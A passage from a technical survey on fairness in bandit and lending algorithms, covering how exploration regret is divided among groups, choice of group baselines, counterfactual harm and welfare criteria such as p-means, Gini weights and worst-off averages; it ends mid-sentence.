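The pattern also appears quickly. Baek and Farias simulated a similar problem with average rewards of 0, 0.5 and 0.7, two equally sized groups and 3,000 rounds. Averaged over 500 runs, the better-off group's regret stayed almost constant after about 200 rounds, while the other group's kept rising.

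With contextual bandits, it is harder to predict which groups will bear the regret from exploration. A regret-optimal policy still explores where doing so adds the least regret, but which contexts those are depends on the whole problem, and Baek and Farias have no general theorem for this case. They did calculate how regret would be divided among three racial groups for warfarin, a blood thinner for which the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. They used a linear model fitted to data from 5,700 patients. Under the regret-optimal policy, one group's regret would be $71.1\log T$, only slightly less than the $78.6\log T$ it would incur if the policy served that group alone, while each of the other two groups would have its regret reduced by more than 90%. The first group would bear about nine tenths of the total regret. These figures describe the long-run behaviour of a fitted model,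 and no hospital has dosed patients this way, but they suggest that very unequal divisions are not confined to invented examples.

### Free riding

Group B is in the position of a free rider, though its patients did not choose to be. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2020) studies people who do choose to free ride, such as diners who let others try restaurants and then read the reviews. A learner who relies only on personal experience has regret of at least order $\log t$. A free rider who observes that learner's choices and results can keep regret below a constant if the learner tries every option often enough, as users of standard algorithms do. Seeing only the choices is often sufficient, because a learner with sublinear regret eventually picks the best option most of the time.

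Free riding is harder for someone with unusual needs. When people value the features of a restaurant differently, Jung and colleagues' guarantee applies only if the free rider's context is a combination of other people's contexts with small weights. The free rider must also know those contexts and see the resulting rewards. A small group unlike everyone else may therefore learn little from the majority's experience and have to do its own exploring.

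### When the majority's data make a minority worse off

In Baek and Farias's theorem, the presence of other groups neither helps nor harms the group that bears the burden. Raghavan and colleagues show that it can also harm a group. They compare minority regret (the minority's group regret) when an algorithm runs on the whole population and when the same algorithm runs on the minority alone.

In their example, an algorithm sends each driver over one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Of the minority, 95% can reach only the bottom bridge and 5% can use either, so only one driver in 400 has a choice. The better bridge has an average reward of $1/2$ and the other has $1/2-1/\sqrt{T}$.

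The algorithm is LinUCB, which extends Upper Confidence Bound to linear contextual bandits. It adds a bonus to each bridge's average reward, and the bonus shrinks as more drivers cross that bridge. In the whole population, the top bridge gets about 19 times as many crossings as the bottom one, so the bottom bridge has the larger bonus and LinUCB sends drivers who can use either bridge to the bottom one. When LinUCB runs on the minority alone, nearly all drivers cross the bottom bridge, so it sends those who can use either to the top one. The difference of $1/\sqrt{T}$ between the bridges is too small to outweigh the bonuses within $T$ rounds.

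So which bridge these drivers take depends on who else is on the road, and very little on which bridge is better. If the top bridge is better, minority regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ when the majority is also present, but stays below a constant when the minority is alone. If the bottom bridge is better, the results are reversed, and the majority's presence greatly reduces minority regret.

The algorithm cannot tell when the majority's data do harm, so it cannot ignore them only in those cases. Distinguishing two averages that differ by $1/\sqrt{T}$ takes on the order of $T$ observations. After $T$ rounds the algorithm still has a real chance of mistaking one situation for the other, and this chance does not shrink as $T$ grows. Raghavan and colleagues prove that if each bridge is equally likely to be the better one, every algorithm has expected minority regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, whether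 or not it uses the majority's data. Therefore, no algorithm can come close to the better of LinUCB's two results in both situations.

Baek and Farias reply that the example is "somewhat pathological" because it depends on a fixed horizon. The longer the algorithm runs, the smaller the difference between the bridges has to be for the example to work. If the difference stays fixed while $T$ grows, drivers without a choice keep supplying data on both bridges, and under KL-UCB the minority's regret divided by $\log T$ goes to zero. A minority on its own would have to test the top bridge itself and would incur regret if that bridge were worse, so in the long run the majority's presence can only help the minority.

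This is correct about the long run, but the loss before then can be considerable. Suppose the top bridge is better by 0.1, a million drivers arrive, and LinUCB uses the smallest bonus that Raghavan and colleagues' theorem allows. If we ignore random variation in the averages, LinUCB keeps choosing the bottom bridge for roughly the first 65,000 rounds. In that time, about 160 minority drivers take the worse route and lose about 16 units in total. If LinUCB had run on the minority alone, it would have sent nearly all of them over the top bridge. The loss stops growing after those rounds, which is why Baek and Farias can treat it as insignificant. But if an operator replaces the system after 50,000 rounds, the loss is still growing at that point.

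### Diverse contexts and the greedy algorithm

Raghavan and colleagues also find conditions under which the harm nearly disappears. They add a little random noise to every feature of every available action, so that contexts vary in all directions. With enough variation, a batch of a greedy algorithm's choices contains the information needed to estimate the reward of any action, so the algorithm can learn without deliberately exploring. For instance, if one action's features lie halfway between those of two others, a linear model can estimate its reward by averaging their rewards.

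Under these conditions, they compare the greedy algorithm, run on the whole population, with any other algorithm, run on either the whole population or the minority alone. Averaged over a prior distribution for the unknown reward function, the greedy algorithm's minority regret is at most a certain factor times the other algorithm's, plus a small term. The factor grows only with powers of $\log T$, and in this sense the majority's harmful effect almost vanishes. The factor is also proportional to $1/\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Setting $\rho=0.1$ makes the factor 100 times larger than at $\rho=1$, so the guarantee is weak for a system that runs only briefly.

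An algorithm can also match other algorithms without having low regret. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2020) prove in *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* that if all actions in a round receive identical noise, every algorithm still has regret of about order $\sqrt{T}$ on some problems.

Greedy algorithms do much worse outside linear models. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, trace their failures to decoys. A decoy is an incorrect reward function under which an inferior action appears best but still has its true average reward. If a decoy exists, a greedy algorithm can get stuck on the inferior action forever, as in Foster and Rakhlin's two-action example, though the probability of this may be very small. Linear contextual bandits avoid this problem when contexts are diverse enough, but can have it when contexts vary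 in too few directions. If the only assumption is that similar contexts have similar rewards, greedy algorithms fail on almost every problem.

A lender who approves or refuses loans does not meet Raghavan and colleagues' diversity condition. A refusal has a reward of 0 whatever the applicant's features are, so random variation in those features does not make refusals more informative. The condition also requires features to vary slightly, which a yes-or-no feature such as having a credit card cannot do. If the lender's model has a separate coefficient for people without a credit card and the lender refuses all of them, loans to other people provide no information about that coefficient.

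## Choosing the groups and the baseline for each

Before calculating a group's loss, an evaluator has to decide whose gains and losses count, who belongs to the group, and what its members should have received instead. Each decision can change the verdict on the same policy and applicants.

### The lender's reward and the borrower's benefit

So far a loan has been worth as much to the applicant as to the lender. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) drops this assumption. It gives the lender a utility for each loan and tracks the borrower's side separately, as a change in credit score. For an applicant who repays with probability $\rho$, the expected change is

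$$\Delta=c_+\,\rho+c_-\,(1-\rho),$$

where $c_+$ is the number of points gained by repaying and $c_-$, a negative number, is the change after a default.

With the score changes from Lindner and colleagues' simulation, +75 for repayment and −150 for default, a borrower gains on average only if $\rho$ is above 2/3. The lender in the running example breaks even at 1/2. A group that repays 60% of the time falls between these thresholds, so each loan earns the lender 0.1 on average but lowers the borrower's score by an average of 15 points. Measured by the lender's reward, a policy that refuses this whole group has a per-member regret of 0.1. Measured by credit scores, refusing is the right decision, and the policy that approves everyone has regret. For the group S from the earlier examples (100 of 10,000 applicants, each with a 70% chance of repaying), approving is right by both measures, because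 a loan also raises the borrower's score by 7.5 points on average.

The conflict can be much worse. Payday loans are small, short-term loans at very high interest. The University of Nottingham's *Society and communities* describes British borrowers who often repaid far more than they had borrowed, with interest rates above 5,000% on some loans. If someone borrows £200, pays £350 in instalments and charges and then defaults on the rest, the lender is still £150 ahead.

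Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt (2019), in *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?*, matched 99% of the payday loans approved in the United Kingdom over two years to credit files. They compared applicants on either side of the lenders' credit-score cutoffs, who should otherwise be much alike. They found that the loans briefly gave borrowers ready money, then caused persistent increases in defaults and pushed borrowers past their overdraft limits. This method measures the effect on people close to a cutoff, who are the people a lender would start approving if it lowered the cutoff to explore.

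Comparing the lender's reward across groups can also mislead. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a US fintech lender, found that loans to Black borrowers earned less than loans to other racial groups, and loans to men less than loans to women. Someone who took profit as the measure of how well each group fares would conclude that Black borrowers and men fare worst. The audit draws the opposite conclusion. If a lender prices loans accurately, every group should be about equally profitable, so a low profit suggests that the borrowers got cheap loans for their level of risk. (Only actual loans earn a profit, so this test cannot detect exclusion.)

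An evaluator who wants to know whether a lending policy harms people needs some measure of how its decisions affect them. The lender's reward isn't a safe substitute, although the lender's and borrowers' interests don't always conflict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a lender pursuing short-term profit can benefit borrowers in the long run.

### Attributes, combinations and regions

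Suppose a lender reports its approvals by sex and by age:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 6,480 of 8,100 (80%) | 810 of 900 (90%) | 7,290 of 9,000 (81%) |
| Older | 810 of 900 (90%) | 0 of 100 (0%) | 810 of 1,000 (81%) |
| All ages | 7,290 of 9,000 (81%) | 810 of 1,000 (81%) | 8,100 of 10,000 (81%) |

Men and women have the same approval rate, and so do younger and older applicants, yet the lender has refused every older woman. The totals don't show this because the rates for younger women and older men are high.

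Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give a starker example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. In a population split evenly by race and sex, a classifier accepts only black men and white women, and it accepts all of them. Each race and each sex has an acceptance rate of 50%, but the rate for black women is zero. Kearns and colleagues report similar fairness violations when applying standard learning methods to real data.

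Checking combinations of attributes is safer than checking each attribute separately, because equal approval rates in every combination guarantee equal rates for each attribute (*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, 2025). This holds because an attribute's rate is a weighted average over its combinations. But the number of combinations grows quickly, leaving few people in each (*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, 2026). With ten yes-or-no attributes, there are 20 groups defined by a single attribute and 1,024 defined by all ten. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (2020) also counts groups that leave some attributes open, such as older women of any race, for a total of $3^{10}=59{,}049$.

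More generally, a group could be any region of the feature space, such as everyone for whom a weighted sum of age, income and years at the same address is below a threshold. But an evaluator can't demand good treatment for every conceivable set of people because, as Kearns and colleagues note, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassified. They admit only regions that fairly simple rules can describe, so that an evaluator with a large enough dataset can tell real disparities from chance. The next section covers how to search for a harmed region that nobody has named.

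Kearns and colleagues' measure multiplies the gap between a group's acceptance rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population. For the older women in the table, this gives $0.01\times 0.81=0.0081$, so an auditor who tolerates anything up to 0.01 would pass a policy that refuses all of them. Kearns and colleagues defend the weighting because estimates for tiny groups are unreliable. That is a good reason to ignore a small gap in a small group, but chance does not explain 100 refusals out of 100 when the overall approval rate is 81%. It is better to report the gap and the group's size separately.

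### Group regret

Approval rates show who was refused but not whether the refusals were mistakes. Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, compare the policy's decisions about each group with the best available rule for that group. With losses in place of rewards, their group regret for a group $g$ is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(g)=\sum_{t\in N_g}L_t-\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}(g)}\sum_{t\in N_g}L_t(f).$$

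Here $N_g$ is the set of rounds in which a member of $g$ arrives. If that person belongs to several groups, the round counts towards each of them. $L_t$ is the policy's expected loss in round $t$, and $L_t(f)$, which lies between 0 and 1, is the loss that decision rule $f$ would have caused in that round. $\mathcal{F}(g)$ is the set of rules the evaluator compares the policy against. The first term is the policy's expected loss on the group's members, and the second is the loss from the single rule in $\mathcal{F}(g)$ that would have served them best. The lender, an outside body or the group itself can add rules to $\mathcal{F}(g)$.

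One of the misleading comparators from earlier was the best single credit-score cutoff for everybody. That cutoff refused the 100 members of S along with 400 bad risks who had the same low score, so refusing S caused no regret. Choosing the best rule separately for each group corrects this. The best cutoff for S alone approves S, so group regret equals the full loss of 20 units.

This works only if the evaluator picks the right group. If the group is everyone with the low score, the best cutoff again refuses all 500. A policy that used other information to approve 60 members of S and refuse everyone else would earn 12 units, so the larger group's regret would be −12. Yet the policy would have wrongly refused the other 40 members of S. Ling and Ziani point out that a group's regret can be negative while people in it with a particular combination of attributes still lose.

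Group regret is a sum, so an evaluator should compare groups of different sizes by their per-member regret. Suppose every applicant in the approval table repays with probability 0.7, so each refusal adds 0.2 to regret. Total regret is then 324 for younger men and 20 for older women, but regret per member is 0.04 for younger men and 0.2 for older women. Ling and Ziani prove that worst-case group regret is at least proportional to the square root of the group's expected arrivals, so even a good learning policy will tend to have more regret per member in smaller groups. By that bound alone, a group of 100 could have ten times the per-member regret of a group of 10,000.

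Adding up the regrets of overlapping groups counts people more than once. In the approval table, the regrets of men, women, younger and older applicants add up to 760, twice the true total of 380. The four combinations of sex and age don't overlap, so their regrets add up to 380.

### Overlapping groups judged by error rates

Overlap causes a deeper problem for measures built from error rates. In lending, a group's false-negative rate is the share refused a loan among members who would repay, and its false-positive rate is the share given a loan among members who would default. Suppose a lender wants the unweighted average of these two rates to be as low as possible for each group. Blum and Lykouris prove that the lender may be unable to achieve this for two overlapping groups at once, even if it has a good rule for each.

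In their example, put in terms of loans, groups A and B have 100 members each, and 20 people belong to both. The 80 people only in A would all repay, and the 80 only in B would all default. Of the 20 people in both, 10 would repay, but no feature identifies which ones.

A's own rule approves the 80 and refuses the 20. It refuses 10 of A's 90 good borrowers and approves none of the bad ones, so the average of the two error rates is $\tfrac12(\tfrac19+0)=\tfrac1{18}$. B's own rule refuses B's 80 and approves the 20. It approves 10 of B's 90 bad borrowers and refuses none of the good ones, so the average is again 1/18.

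The lender can't follow both rules for the shared members. If it approves each of them with probability $p$, A's average is $\tfrac{p}{2}+\tfrac{1-p}{18}$ and B's is $\tfrac{1-p}{2}+\tfrac{p}{18}$. The best compromise, $p=\tfrac12$, gives both groups an average of 5/18, five times what each would have under its own rule. Any other choice makes one group worse off. More data would not help. The same thing can happen with any fixed weighting that gives both rates some weight.

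This happens because the same mistake has a different weight in each group. A has 10 members who would default, so one bad loan adds 1/10 to its false-positive rate, while one wrongful refusal adds only 1/90 to its false-negative rate. In B the weights are reversed. A therefore does better if the lender refuses the shared members, and B does better if it approves them.

Plain error, the share of members about whom the lender is wrong, avoids this because a mistake adds the same 1/100 to either group's error. Whatever the lender does with the 20 shared members, it will be wrong about 10 of them on average, which gives each group the same 10% error as its own rule. More generally, if one rule makes fewer mistakes than another on the shared members, using it for those members lowers both groups' error. Group regret also has this property as long as a decision's value to a person does not depend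 on which group is being assessed. *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization* (Lee, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) describes low regret in every group as one of the few fairness criteria known not to require a trade-off with overall accuracy. A later section covers what learning such a policy requires.

### Fairness in every context and round

All these measures average over a group's members. Zhang and Wang propose a stricter requirement, uniform fairness, that does not. A policy is $(1-\delta)$-fair if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, in every round and every context, including contexts that seldom or never occur, it chooses one option with higher probability than another only if that option's true expected reward in that context is higher. Zhang and Wang argue that weaker requirements, such as fairness on average or only in the contexts that occur, can miss unjustified treatment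 in rare contexts.

But their definition protects the options, not the users. The options are the creators on a video platform or the sellers in a marketplace. A video platform that always picked creators at random would satisfy the definition because it never favours any creator, but its viewers would get poor recommendations.

In lending, where the options are "approve" and "refuse", the definition happens to help the applicant. Approving a member of S has the higher expected reward, so the lender could never refuse such a person with a probability above one half. This would rule out systematic exclusion of S. But the reward is the lender's, so the same rule would protect access to a payday loan that ruins the borrower. Zhang and Wang's algorithms also have guarantees only for contexts that vary continuously, which leaves out groups defined by a yes-or-no feature such as having no credit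 card.

### Four baselines for one group

Suppose a learning policy approves 60 of the 100 members of S. A loan is again worth 0.5 to a borrower who repays and −0.5 to one who defaults, and the policy gives S an average of 0.12 per member. Before the policy, loan officers approved 75 of the 100. A lender that served only S would have approved 50, because it would have had only S's records to learn from.

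| Baseline | Members approved | Utility per member | The policy's result compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule for S | 100 | 0.20 | 0.08 worse |
| Practice before deployment | 75 | 0.15 | 0.03 worse |
| S served alone | 50 | 0.10 | 0.02 better |
| Default action "refuse" | 0 | 0 | 0.12 better |

The best rule for the group is the hardest baseline to match, and a new policy will nearly always fall short of it at first because it has to learn. The lender may also be unable to use the best rule. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* notes that adding race and gender to the lender's risk model would correct its errors but violate US fair-lending law. In such a case the group still loses relative to the baseline, but the lender can't legally fix this by adding those variables.

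Previous practice is easy to find in the records, and it is the right baseline for asking whether the new policy made people worse off. But this baseline includes any earlier exclusion. LendingClub made no loans to applicants with recorded scores below 660, so a policy that kept refusing them all would show no loss for them relative to this baseline.

The baseline of what a group would get alone can be defined in two ways. Blum and Lykouris treat low group regret as a sign that the group has no reason to leave and set up its own lending agency, and they assume it would already have its best rule when it left. Raghavan and colleagues run the same algorithm on the minority alone, so their baseline includes the poor decisions made while the algorithm learns. With only a small group's data, the algorithm may learn so slowly that almost any policy beats this second baseline. Matching it is also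 a weak achievement, since in the earlier hospital example group A did exactly as well as it would have alone, while group B got all the savings from shared results.

Another group's results would make a poor baseline. Blum and Lykouris argue that a hospital with too little data on a minority could equalise error rates between the groups by deliberately treating the majority worse, without helping anyone.

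The best rule for the group is the most useful of the four baselines for detecting exclusion. The other three can all be zero for a group that has never had a loan, in which case a policy that keeps refusing everyone in the group passes. But estimating what the best rule would have achieved requires outcomes for refused applicants.

### Counterfactual harm

The default action in the last row comes from Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, who define harm by asking what would have happened to the same person otherwise. If a person with features $x$ received action $a$ and had outcome $y$, the harm compared with a default action $\bar a$ is

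$$h=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\;U(\bar a)-U(a)\}\;\big|\;a,x,y\big],$$

where $U(a)$ is the utility the person actually received and $U(\bar a)$ is what they would have received under the default. Benefit is the same expression with the two utilities swapped. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in average utility between the action and the default.

In their example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The two treatments have the same survival rate and would have the same regret. But 10% of all patients would have lived untreated and are killed by treatment 2, so its expected harm is 0.1. Treatment 1 has zero expected harm because it kills no one who would have lived without it.

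Whether an action counts as harm depends on the default it is compared with, and Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to the evaluator. If Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, she has harmed him only if the default was that she would. That would be the default if she were a shop assistant and Bob had already paid for the clubs, but not if she were just his friend. Similarly, a doctor who fails to give the standard treatment harms the patient, while a passer-by with no duty of care does not. Whether refusing a loan harms someone therefore depends partly on whether that person had a claim to it.

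Applied to the policy that approves 60 members of S, the two possible defaults give:

| Default action | Who is harmed | Total harm | Total benefit | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 18 borrowers who default | 9 | 21 | +12 |
| Approve | 28 refused applicants who would have repaid | 14 | 6 | −8 |

If the default is "refuse", a refusal can never count as harm, because the person receives the default. A policy that refused everyone in S would therefore have a measured harm of zero.

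Refusal is also the easier default to use. Measuring counterfactual harm normally requires a causal model, since nobody can observe the same person under two different actions. But if a refusal is worth 0 to everyone, a lender can calculate harm relative to refusal from its repayment records. Harm relative to approval falls on refused applicants, for whom the lender has no outcomes, so the measure it can most easily compute leaves out the harm of being refused.

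The choice matters even more when the policy itself is designed to avoid harm. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting $\lambda$ times the harm from utility, where $\lambda$ is the extra weight given to harm. In a model of doses of an antipsychotic drug, they found that a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the treatment's effect. They used values of 10 and 100 for $\lambda$. A lender with $\lambda=10$ and "refuse" as the default would approve only applicants with at least a 92% chance of repaying. It would therefore refuse everyone in S to avoid harming them. If the default were "approve", the same lender would approve anyone with at least an 8% chance.

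## Choosing a criterion that a small group's loss can move

After choosing the groups and a baseline for each, an evaluator needs a criterion that combines everyone's results into a judgement of the policy. Adding up the results ranks Policy A, which refuses all 100 members of S, above Policy B, which refuses a random 1.5% of the 10,000 applicants. Several other criteria rank B first, but some do so only when members of S get nothing, and others depend on choices that an evaluator could easily get wrong.

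### Criteria for named groups

If the evaluator can identify S, the most direct criterion is the highest per-member regret in any group, which is 0.2 for A and 0.003 for B.

Comparing the groups' total regrets instead would rank A first. The largest group total is 20 under A, all of it in S, and 29.7 under B, where the other 9,900 applicants lose 0.003 each. Lee and colleagues give a general method for keeping the largest of several accumulated losses low, but applying it to groups of different sizes requires rescaling the losses first.

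A group may have the worst measured result only because it was unlucky. Suppose a lender approves everyone and then measures realised profit in 1,000 groups of ten borrowers. Regret is zero in every group, but there is about an 80% chance that at most two borrowers repay in at least one group. Such a group would appear to have lost 0.5 or more per member. An evaluator can guard against this by setting a minimum group size or by checking how large a gap chance alone would produce.

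A gentler criterion is the mean of the groups' average utilities, weighting every group equally. For S and everyone else, this gives 0.1 for A and 0.197 for B. The result depends on how the evaluator divides the other applicants. If they form nine groups instead of one, A's score rises to 0.18, and if they form 66 or more, A ranks first again. A lender that chooses its own reporting categories could therefore make S's loss barely affect the score without changing any decisions.

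### Means that favour people who are badly off

Other criteria need no groups because they work on individual results. The best-known family is the $p$-mean. If person $i$ has utility $u_i$ and there are $n$ people, it is

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p=1$ this is the ordinary average, and with $p=-1$ the harmonic mean. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which economists call Nash social welfare, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity it becomes the utility of the worst-off person. For any $p$ below 1, moving a little utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises the score.

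*Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Barman, Khan and colleagues, 2022) defines Nash regret as the best action's average reward minus the geometric mean of the expected rewards in all rounds. *p-Mean Regret for Stochastic Bandits* (Krishna, John and colleagues, 2024) extends the definition to other values of $p$. Nash regret is never lower than average regret, as *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025) points out, because a geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average of the same numbers.

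The table compares A and B with a variant of A that gives each member of S a utility of 0.05, perhaps through a very small loan. It also includes two criteria explained below.

| Criterion, applied to persons | A | A, with 0.05 for S | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.1980 | 0.1985 | 0.1970 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.1972 | 0.1970 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0.1942 | 0.1970 |
| Gini-weighted average | 0.1960 | 0.19702 | 0.1970 |
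| Average of the worst-off 10% | 0.1800 | 0.1850 | 0.1970 |

Both the geometric and the harmonic mean favour the badly off, yet in the middle column the geometric mean ranks A above B and the harmonic mean does not. To see why, let a small share $s$ of people get $1/r$ of what everyone else gets, and write $q=-p$. The $p$-mean then falls by a fraction of about

$$s\cdot\frac{r^{q}-1}{q}.$$

Members of S get a quarter of what others get, so $r=4$. The factor multiplying $s$ is 0.75 for the ordinary average, 1.39 for the geometric mean and 3 for the harmonic mean. Policy B lowers each of these means by 1.5%. Since S is 1% of applicants, B ranks first only if the factor is above about 1.5. If S were a tenth as large, the factor would have to exceed about 15, which requires $p$ below about −2.7.

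A concave criterion (one that favours more equal results) can therefore still overlook a small group. A very low $p$ avoids this but lets one person's result move the mean a lot. At $p=-10$, a single person with 0.05 among 10,000 people with 0.2 lowers the mean from 0.2 to about 0.125.

*Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) makes a stronger claim for the geometric mean, saying that policies have large Nash regret if they severely disadvantage anyone. This is true only when that person's utility is close to zero. In the example, giving S a quarter of the normal utility leads to a Nash regret of 0.0028, which is lower than B's 0.003.

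### The trouble with zero

One person with a utility of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero. This criterion therefore ranks B above A, but it also gives A the same score as a policy that refuses all 10,000 applicants. Barman and colleagues show how sensitive the measure is with an extreme example. One action always gives a reward of 1, and the other almost never gives any, with an average reward of at most $(2e)^{-T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. The Upper Confidence Bound algorithm tries the bad action at least $\log T$ times, in rounds that are nearly predictable in advance. Those few rounds bring the geometric mean down to at most $1/T$. In a run of a million rounds, about 14 bad ones put Nash regret almost at its maximum, although average regret is tiny.

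A lender does best to refuse an applicant who would probably default, and a refusal is worth 0. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so every sensible lending policy would have a geometric mean of zero. Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, assume that every action has a non-negative expected reward and that the best action has a positive one. They have in mind clinical trials in which doctors have already screened out harmful treatments. Lending has no equivalent screening, and the best available result for a bad risk is zero rather than positive.

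Adding a constant to every utility removes the zeros but can change the ranking. If everyone has 1 unit of welfare before applying, the geometric mean is 1.1978 under A and 1.1970 under B, so A ranks first. An evaluator would need a good reason for choosing the starting level, and the repayment data do not provide one.

Nash regret can also miss the harm to S, depending on how the evaluator calculates expected reward. It was meant to protect patients who arrive early, while the algorithm is still experimenting. In Barman and colleagues' model, the people who arrive are all alike, so the expected reward in a round does not depend on who arrives. If an evaluator takes that expectation before knowing who the applicant is, Policy A has an expected reward of $0.99\times 0.2=0.198$ in every round. The geometric mean over 10,000 rounds is then also 0.198, so Nash regret is 0.002, the same as average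 regret, and does not reveal the exclusion of S. To protect S, the evaluator has to calculate each applicant's expected reward given that applicant's features.

### Weights that depend on rank

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, use a different criterion, the generalised Gini welfare function. It sorts people from worst off to best off and takes a weighted average,

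$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,u_{(i)},\qquad w_1>w_2>\dots>w_n>0,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i=1,$$

where $u_{(1)}$ is the lowest utility. Different weights give different criteria. Nearly equal weights bring it close to the ordinary average, and putting almost all the weight on $u_{(1)}$ brings it close to the utility of the worst-off person.

The table uses the standard Gini weights, $w_i=(2(n-i)+1)/n^2$. These give the worst-off person nearly twice the average weight and the best-off person almost none. Members of S therefore count about double, which is enough to rank B above A. But doubling their weight only halves the group size below which exclusion goes undetected, from 1.5% of applicants to about 0.75%. When members of S get 0.05, A ranks first by 0.00002. Weights that fall more steeply from the worst-off to the best-off would protect smaller groups.

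Rank-based weights can handle zero and negative utilities, and adding a constant to everyone's utility leaves the ranking unchanged. But in Markov decision processes with discounted rewards, they can give a decision-maker a reason to abandon a plan partway through. Siddique and colleagues give an example in which the best plan from the starting state is no longer the best once the process reaches the next state. With average rewards, they prove that one policy is best from every starting state, provided early mistakes are reversible.

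These weights can also rank policies that have equal regret. A lender with money for only 9,900 loans has the same regret whether it refuses S in every period or chooses borrowers by lottery. The lottery gives everyone 0.198, while refusing S gives a Gini-weighted average of 0.196. Siddique and colleagues note that random choices can be fairer than any fixed rule, and the lottery is the fairer policy here.

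### Expected and realised results

B's figure of 0.197 is an expectation, calculated before the lender draws lots. After the draw, B has refused about 150 people and A has refused 100. If an evaluator looks only at who got a loan in one period and values each loan at 0.2, the worst-off 10% average 0.17 under B and 0.18 under A. Every criterion that ignores both group membership and repeat applications would then rank A first.

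Researchers disagree about whether to calculate welfare from the returns in each run or from expected returns. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues for calculating welfare in each possible run and then averaging. In its example, one policy tosses a coin and gives everything to one of two users, while another gives both users slightly less than half. Each user expects 0.5 from the coin toss, so averaging returns first gives that policy slightly higher Nash welfare than the other. But in every run of the coin toss one user gets nothing, so Nash welfare is zero. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) also measures welfare along the path the algorithm actually takes. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the opposite view, that fairness requires maximising the welfare of expected returns.

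Barman and colleagues also use expected rewards, because with raw rewards one unlucky draw could make the geometric mean zero even when the algorithm had chosen the best action every time. If a lender were judged on raw rewards, every default would count against its fairness.

To detect systematic exclusion, the evaluator should take the model that the lender has actually learned as given and average only over chance in individual decisions and outcomes. Whether a particular borrower repays, or whose name comes up in B's lottery, varies from one application to the next, so averaging over it is reasonable. But a bad start can make the lender refuse S forever. If this happens in a quarter of all possible runs, and S gets loans in the rest, each member's expected utility is 0.15, which hides the runs in which every member gets nothing.

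### The worst-off fraction of people

Another way to avoid naming groups is to average over the worst-off fraction of people. In finance, the same calculation applied to an investment's worst outcomes is called conditional value at risk. With a fraction of 10%, Policy A's worst-off 1,000 people include the 100 members of S and 900 others, so the average is $0.9\times 0.2=0.18$. Policy B's average is 0.197. B ranks first for any fraction below two thirds.

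Williamson and Menon (2019) brought this measure into the study of fair classifiers in *Fairness risk measures*, and *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) describes it as the worst average loss for a subgroup of a given size. The main argument for it is that a group's members cannot on average be worse off than the same number of people taken from the very bottom. If the worst-off 10% average 0.197, every group of at least 1,000 applicants averages at least 0.197, even if nobody has identified it as a group. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022), a survey, also notes that risk measures can even out a model's performance when nobody knows each person's sensitive characteristics.

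The guarantee does not extend to smaller groups. If S were only 0.1% of applicants, the worst-off 10% would average 0.198 under A, and A would rank first. The fraction should be no larger than the smallest group the evaluator wants to protect.

Ranking people by utility also causes a problem here, because people whom the lender is right to refuse fill the bottom of the ranking. Suppose the applicants again include the 400 who repay with probability 0.3. Their utility is at most 0, so the average for the worst-off 4% is also at most 0, whatever the lender does about S. Ranking people by expected regret works better. The 400 then have no regret, and the worst-off 1% are the members of S, with a regret of 0.2 each. However, calculating regret requires an estimate of how likely refused people were to repay.

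An evaluator with many named groups can apply the same idea to the groups themselves. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) averages over the groups with the largest gaps instead of reporting only the largest one. The average is a more lenient criterion, but it keeps one tiny group from deciding the result.

### Protecting unnamed groups when users can leave

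A criterion can also serve as a training objective, which matters most when badly served people leave. In 2018, Hashimoto and colleagues proposed such an objective for services that do not know their users' groups. In their model, more of a group's users leave as the group's average loss rises, and the service retrains on whoever remains.

One of the paper's examples shows how training on average loss can widen a gap between groups. A service must predict one number for everybody. Half the users want −1, the other half want 1, and a user's loss is the squared distance from the prediction. While the groups are the same size, predicting 0 minimizes average loss and gives both groups the same loss. If a few more users leave from the −1 group than from the other, the best prediction moves towards 1. The −1 group's loss then rises, more of its members leave, and the prediction moves further. Under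 the paper's retention rule, any small disturbance starts this cycle. If the loss is the distance itself rather than its square, the prediction jumps straight to the number the larger group wants.

Their remedy is distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the average loss under the least favourable reweighting of the users:

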